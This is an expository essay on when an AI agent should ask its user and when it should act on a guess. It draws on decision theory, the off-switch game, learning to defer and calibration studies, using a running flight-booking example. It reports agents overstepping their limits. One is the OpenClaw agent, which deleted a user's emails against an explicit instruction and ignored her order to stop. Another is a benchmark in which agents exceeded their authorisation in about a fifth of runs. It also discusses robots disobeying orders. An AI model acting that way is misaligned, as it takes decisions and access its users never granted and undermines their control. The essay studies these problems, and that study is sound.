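The philosopher Ruth Chang's work suggests another reason, which would remain even if an agent knew everything about its user. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, contrary to what most people assume. She calls such options "on a par".

The Lisbon flights can illustrate the argument's two steps. Suppose the traveller has thought hard and finds neither flight better. If the two were exactly equal, taking $5 off the direct fare would make the direct flight better. But many travellers would be no closer to a decision at $495 than at $500, so for them the flights were not equal.

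The flights might instead be impossible to compare, which the second step is meant to rule out. At $2,000 the direct flight would clearly be worse than the $320 one, so the traveller can compare them at that price. If the fare then falls $5 at a time to $500, it is hard to believe that any single $5 cut could make the flights impossible for anyone to compare. They are therefore still comparable at $500, although neither is better and they are not equal.

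In later work, including *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang says that when the reasons for each option don't settle a choice, a person can commit to one option, and the commitment gives them a new reason to favour it. Someone choosing between two careers that are on a par can commit to one and so become a person for whom it is the right choice. If Chang is correct, an agent can't find the right option by predicting better, because there isn't one until the user commits. The agent can pick an option, but the user will not have committed to it.

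Critics have a simpler explanation for the first step. One flight may be better for this traveller, who doesn't know which, and $5 is too little to overcome that uncertainty. The philosopher John Broome offers another explanation, that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and has no definite application in such cases. The experiments on postponed choices fit the uncertainty explanation fairly well, since Dhar's students postponed less once they had priced individual features.

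Even if parity exists, it probably matters for only a few of the choices an agent faces. Choosing a layover, for example, rarely changes who someone is. The argument is more persuasive when an agent is helping someone choose between two job offers, draft a eulogy, or decide which of two relatives to visit at Christmas. In those cases the agent can gather facts and explain how the options differ, but it should leave the choice to the user, even if it could predict what the user would say.

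### People who delegate in order not to choose

One objection to all these reasons is that people use an assistant to make fewer decisions, and an agent that hands back every choice involving a preference defeats that purpose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) that it can be paternalistic to make people choose when they would rather not. On this view, respecting people's autonomy includes respecting their decision to let someone else decide.

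This is right about preferences. If the traveller says "you pick, I don't mind", the choice between the flights becomes a means that the agent can settle like any other. Asking again would imply that the traveller didn't mean it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and such adults often hand over decisions, as when they choose an accountant carefully so that they can stop thinking about tax.

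Permission to make one choice doesn't extend to others. A user who tells an agent to "pick any flight" hasn't allowed it to move a client meeting, even if moving it would save $200. Permission can also expire. Zhang and colleagues list old instructions that still seem to apply among the pressures that lead agents to overstep. The new Model Spec contains a related precaution, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site. A model should not store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and inferred preferences should never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

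The delegation also has to come from the user. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco, a Claude Code user, describes growing frustration with an agent that went in directions nobody had approved. Milco found a paragraph in the program's built-in instructions telling the model that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". Milco was watching and could have answered. The paragraph appears only in some configurations, and this is one person's report, but it shows how an agent can treat a choice as delegated when the user has not delegated it.

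Milco's remedy was a set of written rules requiring the agent to ask the user about every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer. Most people would find that exhausting, so a designer can't set one boundary between means and preferences for everybody. Users can, however, set much of it themselves beforehand. According to Anthropic, users of its apps can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and so let Claude read a calendar freely while requiring approval before it sends an invitation. A traveller could do the same with an instruction such as "Ask me about departure times, never about fares under $400."

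### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on when a model should pause, ask or proceed. The differences are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose the agent has narrowed the options for the Lisbon trip to the $320 and $500 flights, the travel policy allows both, the user hasn't stated a preference, and the airline will refund either ticket in full within 24 hours.

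Claude's constitution doesn't settle this in advance, because Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules. It wants Claude to consider what the user is asking for, the deeper goal behind the request, any unstated standards, and the user's right to decide. In its programming examples, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a repair done in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then do it the user's way. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also quotes the constitution as favouring "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. For the two flights, this favours asking. However, Anthropic also regards excessive caution as a real problem, so Claude would have good reason to book without asking if the user's last ten trips had all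 been direct.

Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is expensive, KIberblick reports. So the agent could ask which flight the user wants, or say it is assuming the user prefers the direct one, but it should not silently buy either. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with the user when a new opportunity comes up that the user might want, such as a $330 direct flight that leaves a day earlier.

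The Spec's own example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, so the agent would ask under almost any rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such clear-cut answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The example of the two flights is closer to a difficult case, because nothing has gone wrong and the user might be equally happy whether the agent asks or guesses.

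OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override its principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which no user could do before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but it fits the view that people may delegate more than the default if they say so. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the whole revision as a way for models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a case, while staying faithful to what people intend.

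Under the instruction that Milco found in Claude Code, the model should "proceed without asking" when an action is reversible and follows from the original request. It should stop only for destructive actions or changes of scope that the user must decide. In the travel case, this means buying one of the tickets and reporting it, since the airline will refund either. The instruction gives no guidance on which ticket to buy. It also doesn't clearly cover non-refundable fares, because buying one is irreversible but not obviously destructive or a change of scope.

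The reason for a rule like this is sensible. Someone who starts a long programming job at midnight and finds in the morning that the agent stopped at 12:05 to ask about a file name has lost a night's work. Whether an agent can undo an action also affects how much harm a wrong guess does, which matters when the agent is deciding whether to ask or guess. But it doesn't show whose choice the action was. As Milco puts it, "Reversibility confers no mandate." Emily could have moved every archived thread back to her inbox, but the decision to archive them still wasn't the agent's to make. The Claude Code instruction partly allows for this by covering only actions that follow from the request, so much depends on how broadly the model interprets those words.

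All these rules describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect its Spec, and KIberblick quotes the same admission from the new version.

### Choices that agents kept for themselves

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Unlike Emily, she explicitly reserved the decision, telling the agent "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway and ignored her when she told it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to her computer. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts the episode, including the agent's later reply that it remembered the instruction and had violated it.

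Yue had already specified which choices the agent should hand back, so a better rule for sorting them would not have helped. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its record of the conversation to make room. After such a loss, an agent has no instruction to ask, so designers have reason to store these instructions where the agent won't condense them, or to have the surrounding software require approval for every deletion.

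A single incident can't show how often agents exceed what their users authorised, so Zhang and colleagues tried to measure it. They collected 44 documented cases from sources such as news reports, forums and research papers, and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. The agent was always able to overstep, but never had to in order to finish the task. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked but did not otherwise intervene.

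The study ran every task on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

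The figure doesn't mean that assistants overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks, because Zhang and colleagues built every task around a pressure that might lead an agent to do so. They also counted only the actions they had specified beforehand, so they will have missed other kinds of overstepping. Their comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate:

| Condition | Share of runs in which the agent overstepped |
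|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures only | 23.5% |

More reasoning made no overall difference, and the gap between harmful and harmless overstepping could be chance. Agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under planted instructions, and that gap is probably not chance. The ordinary pressures included a vague request, an urgent item next to the one the agent was working on, and a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden one. Developers may have trained models hard against planted instructions and less against excessive initiative, though the experiment didn't test that explanation. Defending only against attackers would miss the larger share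 of the overstepping in these tasks.

Agents also overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing (14.0 percent of runs) than when they didn't (21.6 percent). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the area of work. But asking may not have caused it, because a model that is careful about its authority may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It always knew what it had authorised and refused everything else, whereas a busy person might just agree. Consulting the user didn't rule out overstepping either, since an agent can ask about one choice and make another without mentioning it.

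These runs took place in a sealed environment with invented accounts, and an agent that thought it was being tested might have been less careful than it would be with a real inbox. Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, according to Mowshowitz, a model should assume that its side effects are real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test.

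## Weighing a question against a guess

Once an agent has set aside the choices that aren't its to make and looked up the facts, it is left with the user's preferences, which it can either ask about or guess. Decision theorists worked out how to weigh the benefits of asking against its drawbacks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and lists several recent attempts to apply it to agents built on language models.

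### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent thinks the traveller to Lisbon is either thrifty or hurried. It scores how well each flight would suit each kind of traveller, out of 100, based on fare and journey time.

| Traveller | Probability | Cheap flight | Direct flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Hurried | 0.4 | 50 | 100 |

If the agent guesses, it should book the cheap flight, which has an expected score of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. The direct flight has an expected score of 76. If the agent asks and gets a truthful answer, it books the flight that suits the traveller and scores 100 either way. Asking raises the expected score by 100 − 80 = 20 points, so the agent should ask if the question inconveniences the user by less than that.

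The same calculation works for any number of actions and answers:

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (expected score of the best action given that answer) − (expected score of the best action without asking)

To decide whether to ask, an agent can compare the expected result of acting on the user's answer with the expected result of acting on its best guess. The first is an average over the answers the user might give. The agent should ask when the first is better than the second by enough to justify interrupting the user.

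Asking can't have negative value as long as the agent is free to ignore the answer, since at worst it does what it would have done anyway. Asking has no value when no possible answer would change what the agent does. For example, if the cheap flight is also better for a hurried traveller, the agent has no reason to ask which kind of traveller it is serving, even if it is completely unsure.

### Close options and costly mistakes

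Now suppose a thrifty traveller would score the cheap flight 100 and the direct one 97, while a hurried traveller would score them 96 and 100. The expected scores are 98.4 and 98.2, even closer than before, but asking is worth only 1.6 points.

An agent that asks whenever its two best options are nearly tied would ask in both cases. In the first, the options are close only because two large losses balance. The wrong flight would lose a thrifty traveller 40 points and a hurried one 50. In the second, the wrong flight would lose the traveller 3 or 4 points. Whether the agent asks should therefore depend on how much the best choice varies with what the user might want and how much the user would lose from a wrong guess, not on closeness alone. Close options led Dhar's students to postpone choosing, so an agent that copied human hesitation could easily ask just because the options are close.

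Confidence alone is no better as a guide. If asking a question loses 5 points, asking about the first pair of flights is worthwhile whenever the probability that the traveller is thrifty lies between 0.125 and 0.9. Asking about the second pair is never worthwhile, because the answer is worth at most 1.7 points. An agent that is 60 percent sure should therefore ask about the first pair but choose from the second pair without asking.

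It is also easy to confuse a fact that affects the result with one that affects the choice. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory that blends sweets from several ingredients, two of which have changed in price. With the old price of glucose syrup, the best possible profit would be $3,250 instead of today's $2,800. But the best blend is the same at either price, so a planner gains nothing by asking about the syrup. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

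Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks around this distinction, in areas such as delivery routes and staff rotas. In each task, a simulated manager knew several facts that were missing from the agent's records. Some of these facts would change the best plan, while others sounded just as important but would not. For instance, one van had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best routes, and another by 10:40, which did not. The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that did not. On the largest tasks, they were no more likely to learn the facts that mattered than the others. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the models tested, asked about 11 questions per task on these and still learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

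These models could plan well enough when they had the information. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given every fact at the start, its plans were nearly optimal, but when it had to ask for facts, 58 percent of its first plans were impossible to carry out. It mainly had trouble working out which missing facts could change the plan.

Judging the value of a question can be hard even in principle, because the value of one answer may depend on another. In a task about shared rides, learning that each passenger's journey was limited to 25 minutes made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it did to one that knew the other missing facts. An agent that values each question separately would not ask about the limit.

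### Cheap corrections and mistaken answers

The figure of 20 points assumes that the booking is final and that the traveller answers correctly. Suppose instead that the traveller would notice a wrong booking and could change it, losing 10 points. If the agent books the cheap flight without asking, a thrifty traveller still scores 100 and a hurried one scores 90. The average is 96, so asking is worth only 4 points.

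Suppose the booking is final but one answer in five is mistaken, perhaps because the traveller replies carelessly or misjudges the layover. An agent that follows the answer gives a thrifty traveller an expected score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, and a hurried one 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. The average is 91.2, so asking is worth 11.2 points. Once about 45 percent of answers are mistaken, the agent does as well by ignoring them.

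| Circumstances | Score if it guesses | Score if it asks | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final booking, correct answers | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong booking changed for 10 | 96 | 100 | 4 |
| Final booking, one answer in five mistaken | 80 | 91.2 | 11.2 |
| Both | 96 | 98 | 2 |

A reversible action therefore needs fewer questions, which supports Claude Code's instruction to proceed without asking when an action can be undone. But being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the traveller notices only half the time, a guess scores 88 and asking is worth 12 points again.

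*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a working system that estimates the value of asking and the value of acting before each step, taking into account what it would learn if the user corrected the action. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user, who in one version had to accept the first answer and in the other could correct it. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, while every other method they compared did the opposite.

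REVOIR also did well on household cooking tasks with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model that other researchers had trained to ask, which satisfied 44 percent. Giving an ordinary model more time to reason did not have the same effect. Models generally asked less when they reasoned more, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the question.

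Corrections from real people may be less useful than simulated ones. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the manager, 43 percent of replies to a wrong plan rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would fix it. A standard simulated manager left the fact out only 7 percent of the time. For example, a traveller might reject a booking by writing "no, not that one", and the agent would still have to find out why.

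### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Besides asking or guessing, an agent can often leave the matter alone. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out how to choose among the three for LookOut, a Microsoft system that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. After training on about a thousand examples, LookOut used the wording of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It then created a draft appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

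The choice depends on how good each response would be if the user did want an appointment and if they didn't. Here are some invented scores on Horvitz's scale from zero to one:

| Response | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, creating one has an expected score of p, asking scores 0.8, and doing nothing scores 1 − 0.8p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and 0.8, and creating the appointment is best above 0.8. While running, the system only has to compare p with these two thresholds.

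The thresholds move when the scores change. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. A user in a rush loses more when the system fails to help, so the system should act even when it is less sure. If an interruption is so unwelcome that asking scores only 0.5 in the table above, asking is never the best response. The system should then do nothing when p is below about 0.56 and act when p is higher.

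Designers sometimes pick a threshold directly, for example by telling an agent to ask whenever it is less than 90 percent sure. Horvitz notes that any such threshold implies a set of scores, even if nobody has written them down. For the Lisbon flights, 90 percent is about right if the agent guesses that the traveller is thrifty and asking a question lowers the score by 5 points. For the second pair of flights, the same threshold would make the agent ask many pointless questions.

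LookOut could also do part of the job. When it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user pick a time. A travel agent can do something similar by holding a seat on the cheap flight without paying for it.

### Whether the person will decide well

An approval request gives the user a veto over one action, so its value depends on how well they use the veto. Suppose the agent could move the traveller to an earlier flight home. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the change would leave them 10 points better off and a 30 percent chance that it would leave them 10 points worse off. Making the change has an expected value of 4, and keeping the current flight has a value of 0. If the traveller approves the change only when it is an improvement, asking has an expected value of 7.

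*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot in this position. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give a person the chance to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. The paper proves that if the person always makes the better choice, the robot never does better by bypassing them. If the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by letting the person decide. The person's decision shows the robot whether the plan is good, so the reasoning is the same as for any free answer.

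The result changes if the person makes mistakes. In the flight example, asking for approval is worse than going ahead if the traveller decides wrongly more than 30 percent of the time. The more certain the robot is that its plan is good, the fewer mistakes it takes to make asking the worse choice. If it is completely certain, any chance of a wrong veto is a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

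"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want, but only as uncertain as the evidence warrants. In its simulations, extra doubt made the robot more willing to wait for a person's decision but less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't fix an agent that asks too rarely by making it doubt everything.

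Later papers relax the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot dealing with an imperfect person will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a machine should sometimes act without waiting when the person reasons perfectly but knows less than it does. For example, if the agent has read about an airport strike and the traveller hasn't, the traveller may veto a sensible change. The agent could mention the strike when it asks, but the paper finds that a limited channel of communication can make waiting less attractive.

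In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask what a robot should do after a person gives it an order. If people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences from the pattern of orders can do better than one that simply obeys, and in the long run it disobeys only the mistaken orders.

That conclusion depends on the robot having the right picture of what people care about. In the simulations, a robot still did better than an obedient one when its model included irrelevant considerations, but it disobeyed too often and could do worse when its model left out relevant ones. Suppose the travel agent knows about fares and journey times but not about the traveller's bad back. The traveller asks for a slower, more expensive flight because it has wider seats. No trade-off between fare and journey time explains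 the request, so an agent that trusts its model will treat it as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest treating orders that a robot's model of human preferences can't account for as a warning that the model may be wrong. Their robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks how often its model could account for them. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. They recommend erring towards obedience until models of human preferences improve, which seems right for an agent that has worked with its user for only a week.

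Researchers who train predictive models face a similar problem, which they call learning to defer. Older systems passed a case to a person whenever the model's confidence was too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how well the person will do. A model may be poor at recognising a rare melanoma that lacks pigment, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should keep the case. Their method therefore trains the model on the results that it and the person achieve together.

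Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that when all mistakes are equally bad, a model should hand a case to a person who is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. If that guess has a 70 percent chance of being right, the model should keep the case when a doctor would be right 65 percent of the time and pass it on when the doctor would be right 90 percent of the time. If consulting the doctor carries a penalty, the doctor's chance of being right must exceed the model's by at least that penalty.

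These systems predict things that are true or false whatever the doctor thinks, such as whether a tumour is malignant. Preferences are different because the traveller's own answer, though sometimes mistaken, is usually the best evidence of them. But the rule does apply when an agent asks its user for facts. An agent that has just read the airline's luggage rules is more likely than the traveller to be right about them, so asking would waste time and could make the result worse.

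### A language model that does the calculation

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way for a language model to work out the value of a question as it goes along, without further training.

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It calculates the expected score of the best action it could take now.
3. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
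4. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer, and finds the best action in that case.
5. It averages these results and subtracts the score from step 2 and the cost of asking.
6. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on four tasks. In the first, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 medical conditions, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points. In the third, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, based on five earlier choices. The fourth was online shopping, with details such as size and colour removed from the request.

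The researchers compared the method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The new method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task.

A confidence threshold can make an agent ask too many questions or too few, as two games show. In the animal game, the new method stopped after eight questions, at 55 percent confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90 percent threshold needed 17 questions to get the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent was 90 percent confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, and it was wrong. The new method kept asking because a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a guess in the animal game, and after 13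 questions it correctly diagnosed constipation.

The results are weaker when questions are expensive. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the two guessing games combined:

| Cost per question | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

At the highest penalty for asking, the agent would have done better by never asking. This can't happen on average if the agent's estimates are right, because it asks only when it expects a gain. The model must therefore have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses. The method works only as well as the model estimates its own uncertainty, which the next section covers.

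With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the same games, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40. An agent gains little by choosing its questions carefully when the penalty for asking is this small.

### Where the numbers come from

Dong and colleagues describe their method as needing no tuning, and it has no confidence threshold to adjust, but someone still had to decide that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal and that each question carries a penalty of 0.05. The team acknowledges that using the same penalty for every question is a simplification, since the tenth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on message length, with none for short messages and a rising one for longer messages.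 Neither team measured these penalties on real users.

The scores for the flights are invented too, but even large errors in them may not change the decision. If asking a question deducts 5 points, the agent should ask about the first pair as long as booking the cheap flight for a hurried traveller would lose more than 12.5 points. The original estimate was 50, so it could be almost four times too high without changing the decision. A designer can check common situations this way and worry only about those where a plausible error would change what the agent does.

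A bigger problem is that the same model usually supplies the probabilities, the scores and the list of things the user might want. If that list omits the possibility that the traveller cares about seat width, the calculation will assign no value to asking about it. If the user has no settled preference, the agent has no score to estimate.

An organisation with many similar tasks can measure errors instead of inventing scores. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one model answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. High-scoring answers go out without human review, and the rest go to an expert. Experts first judge a sample of answers, which the method uses to find the rule that releases the most answers while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

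With an error limit of 5 percent, the share of questions that the system handled alone rose from 2.5 to 24.2 percent as the experts judged more answers, and only about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released almost nothing. A company could set the threshold for routine expense claims this way. The method would not work for a traveller's single trip to Lisbon, which provides no sample to judge. Limiting the number of errors also gives a misspelt vendor name the same weight as a misplaced $10,000.

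### Harm to other people

So far the scores have included only the user's gains and losses. Suppose the traveller's employer pays for the ticket, and the direct flight costs the employer the equivalent of 60 points. With both parties included, the cheap flight now has the higher total even when the traveller is in a hurry, by 50 points to 40. The expected total is 80 if the agent books the cheap flight without asking, but 76 if it asks and then books whatever the traveller wants.

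Asking the traveller made the result worse, even though the answer took no effort to get, because the agent can hardly book the other flight after asking them to choose. Adding the employer's costs to the calculation therefore doesn't help much if the agent then leaves the decision to someone who doesn't pay them. The employer can protect itself better with a travel policy that limits the options before the agent asks.

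Madras and colleagues found a related problem in decisions about other people, such as whether to grant bail. If a model passes its uncertain cases to someone who is biased against some group, the decisions in those cases may be unfair. The researchers trained models to account for this bias, and in experiments with partly simulated data the combined decisions became fairer. An agent that helps a manager shortlist job applicants has the same problem. If it asks the manager about every borderline candidate, those decisions will be only as fair as the manager.

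### Putting a price on the right to decide

The calculation also values the user's decision only for the information it provides. If an agent could predict the answer perfectly, asking would have no value under this calculation, however much the user wanted to choose. A designer might try to correct this by adding points for the user's chance to decide. Bartling and colleagues found that participants kept control until the alternative was worth about 117 points instead of 100, which suggests that such a bonus would reflect a value people do place on choosing for themselves.

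The right size for the bonus is hard to determine. If the agent added 17 points to the value of every question, it would ask about the second pair of Lisbon flights, where the answer itself is worth 1.6, and about almost everything else. So the bonus would have to depend on the person and the subject. A modest bonus makes sense for choices a user has shown they enjoy making, such as picking a restaurant.

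A decision that the user has explicitly reserved has to stay outside the calculation, because a large enough expected gain can outweigh any bonus. Summer Yue told her agent not to act on her emails until she said so. If the agent had treated that instruction as worth 500 points, it would have had reason to delete the emails as soon as it expected to gain 501 by doing so.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead proposes giving a robot the aim of preserving people's power to reach their own goals. A robot with this aim would make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. A large enough gain in one person's power could still outweigh a loss in another's. But commitments are useful even without the rest of the theory. An agent that promises never to delete an email without approval doesn't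 have to recalculate each time whether asking is worthwhile.

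## Recognising doubt that only the user can settle

The choice between the Lisbon flights depended on a 60 percent chance that the traveller was thrifty. An agent has to estimate such probabilities itself and know what it is unsure about. It may be unsure about the user's intent, such as whether this traveller would pay $180 more to avoid a layover; about the world, such as whether the $320 fare is still on sale; or about its own skill, such as whether it can fill in the airline's booking form correctly.

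An agent booking a flight should ask about the user's wishes only when it is unsure what the user wants. It can check the fare by reloading the page, and it can check that it filled in the form correctly by reading the airline's summary before it pays.

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into a part that more data would reduce and a part that it would not. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, cites an objection to using that division here. Uncertainty about a traveller's preference, for example, is reducible for an agent that can ask but not for one that can only read.

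### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest way to get a probability is to have the model write one down. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a review of the field with new experiments, tested this on 300 questions that an agent answered by looking up articles in up to six steps. At each step, the agent estimated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The researchers sorted these estimates into groups with similar values and measured how far each group was from the truth:

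calibration error = Σ (group's share of all estimates) × |group's success rate − group's average estimate|

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| Calibration error | 12.5 points | 24.8 points |
| Estimate minus actual success, early steps | −9.6 points | +24.5 points |
| Estimate minus actual success, late steps | +28.6 points | +60.8 points |

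Gemini answered more questions correctly but judged its own chances worse. Its late-run figure rests on only 13 estimates, but both models grew more overconfident as a run went on, and late in a run is often when an agent is about to commit to something. For Qwen, a formula based only on the number of steps taken had a calibration error of 4.6 points, making its probabilities more accurate than the model's own. However, Gemini's estimates were better than the step count at telling successful runs from failures. In household tasks with another model, the step count was better at this too.

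Even an accurate estimate of its chance of success would not be enough for the agent to decide whether to ask the user. The estimate could be 55 percent because the request is vague, or because the request is clear but the task is hard.

### Robots that ask for help

An older way of coping with unreliable probabilities is KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues developed for robots in 2023. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the robot asks a person for help when too many plans remain plausible. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that tolerates errors in the model's probabilities. In a simple version, the technique works like this:

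1. The designer collects requests for which the right action is known, say 99 of them, and records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action in each case.
2. The designer picks an acceptable error rate ε, say 10 percent, sorts the n recorded scores from low to high, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is the 90th.
3. For a new request, the robot keeps every action whose own score is no higher than that one. If the 90th score is 0.85, it keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.15.
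4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks.

If the model gives the cheap flight a probability of 0.6 and the direct one 0.4, both options remain and the agent asks the user. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, only the cheap flight remains and the agent books it. The remaining actions will include the right one at least 90 percent of the time, provided that new requests resemble the collected ones. An overconfident model often gives the right action a low probability, which raises the recorded scores and makes the agent ask more often.

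However, the technique doesn't identify the source of the doubt, because several actions can remain whether the request is vague or the model is bad at the task. The guarantee also weakens over a long task. If each of ten decisions has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 50 percent. Lin and colleagues describe newer methods that set the thresholds for several stages together.

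In a later test, robots complied with requests despite physical uncertainty. A robot's model can produce a signal of uncertainty that the rest of the system doesn't use. Some researchers now propose estimating how much asking would help instead of the risk of failure, because two runs with the same risk may differ in whether a question can still prevent failure.

### Scoring the request separately from the action

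Matsnev has the model report two numbers. Before choosing an action, it rates how incomplete the request is. A rating of 0 means only one interpretation is correct, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about some detail, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then chooses an action and separately states its confidence that the action will help, given its current understanding of the task. The agent asks the user if the incompleteness rating is 0.5 or more, and otherwise acts.

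An agent comparing a hundred similar shirts for a user who specified everything can report low confidence and keep looking, but if the user only said "find me a shirt", it can report that the request is vague and ask about the size.

Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half the requests, so that a household instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". The comparison used F1, which combines the share of incomplete requests an agent catches with the share of its questions that are warranted. On the household tasks, the two-number method scored 73 percent higher than a method with a single confidence figure, and 36 percent higher than one that also remembered its earlier figures.

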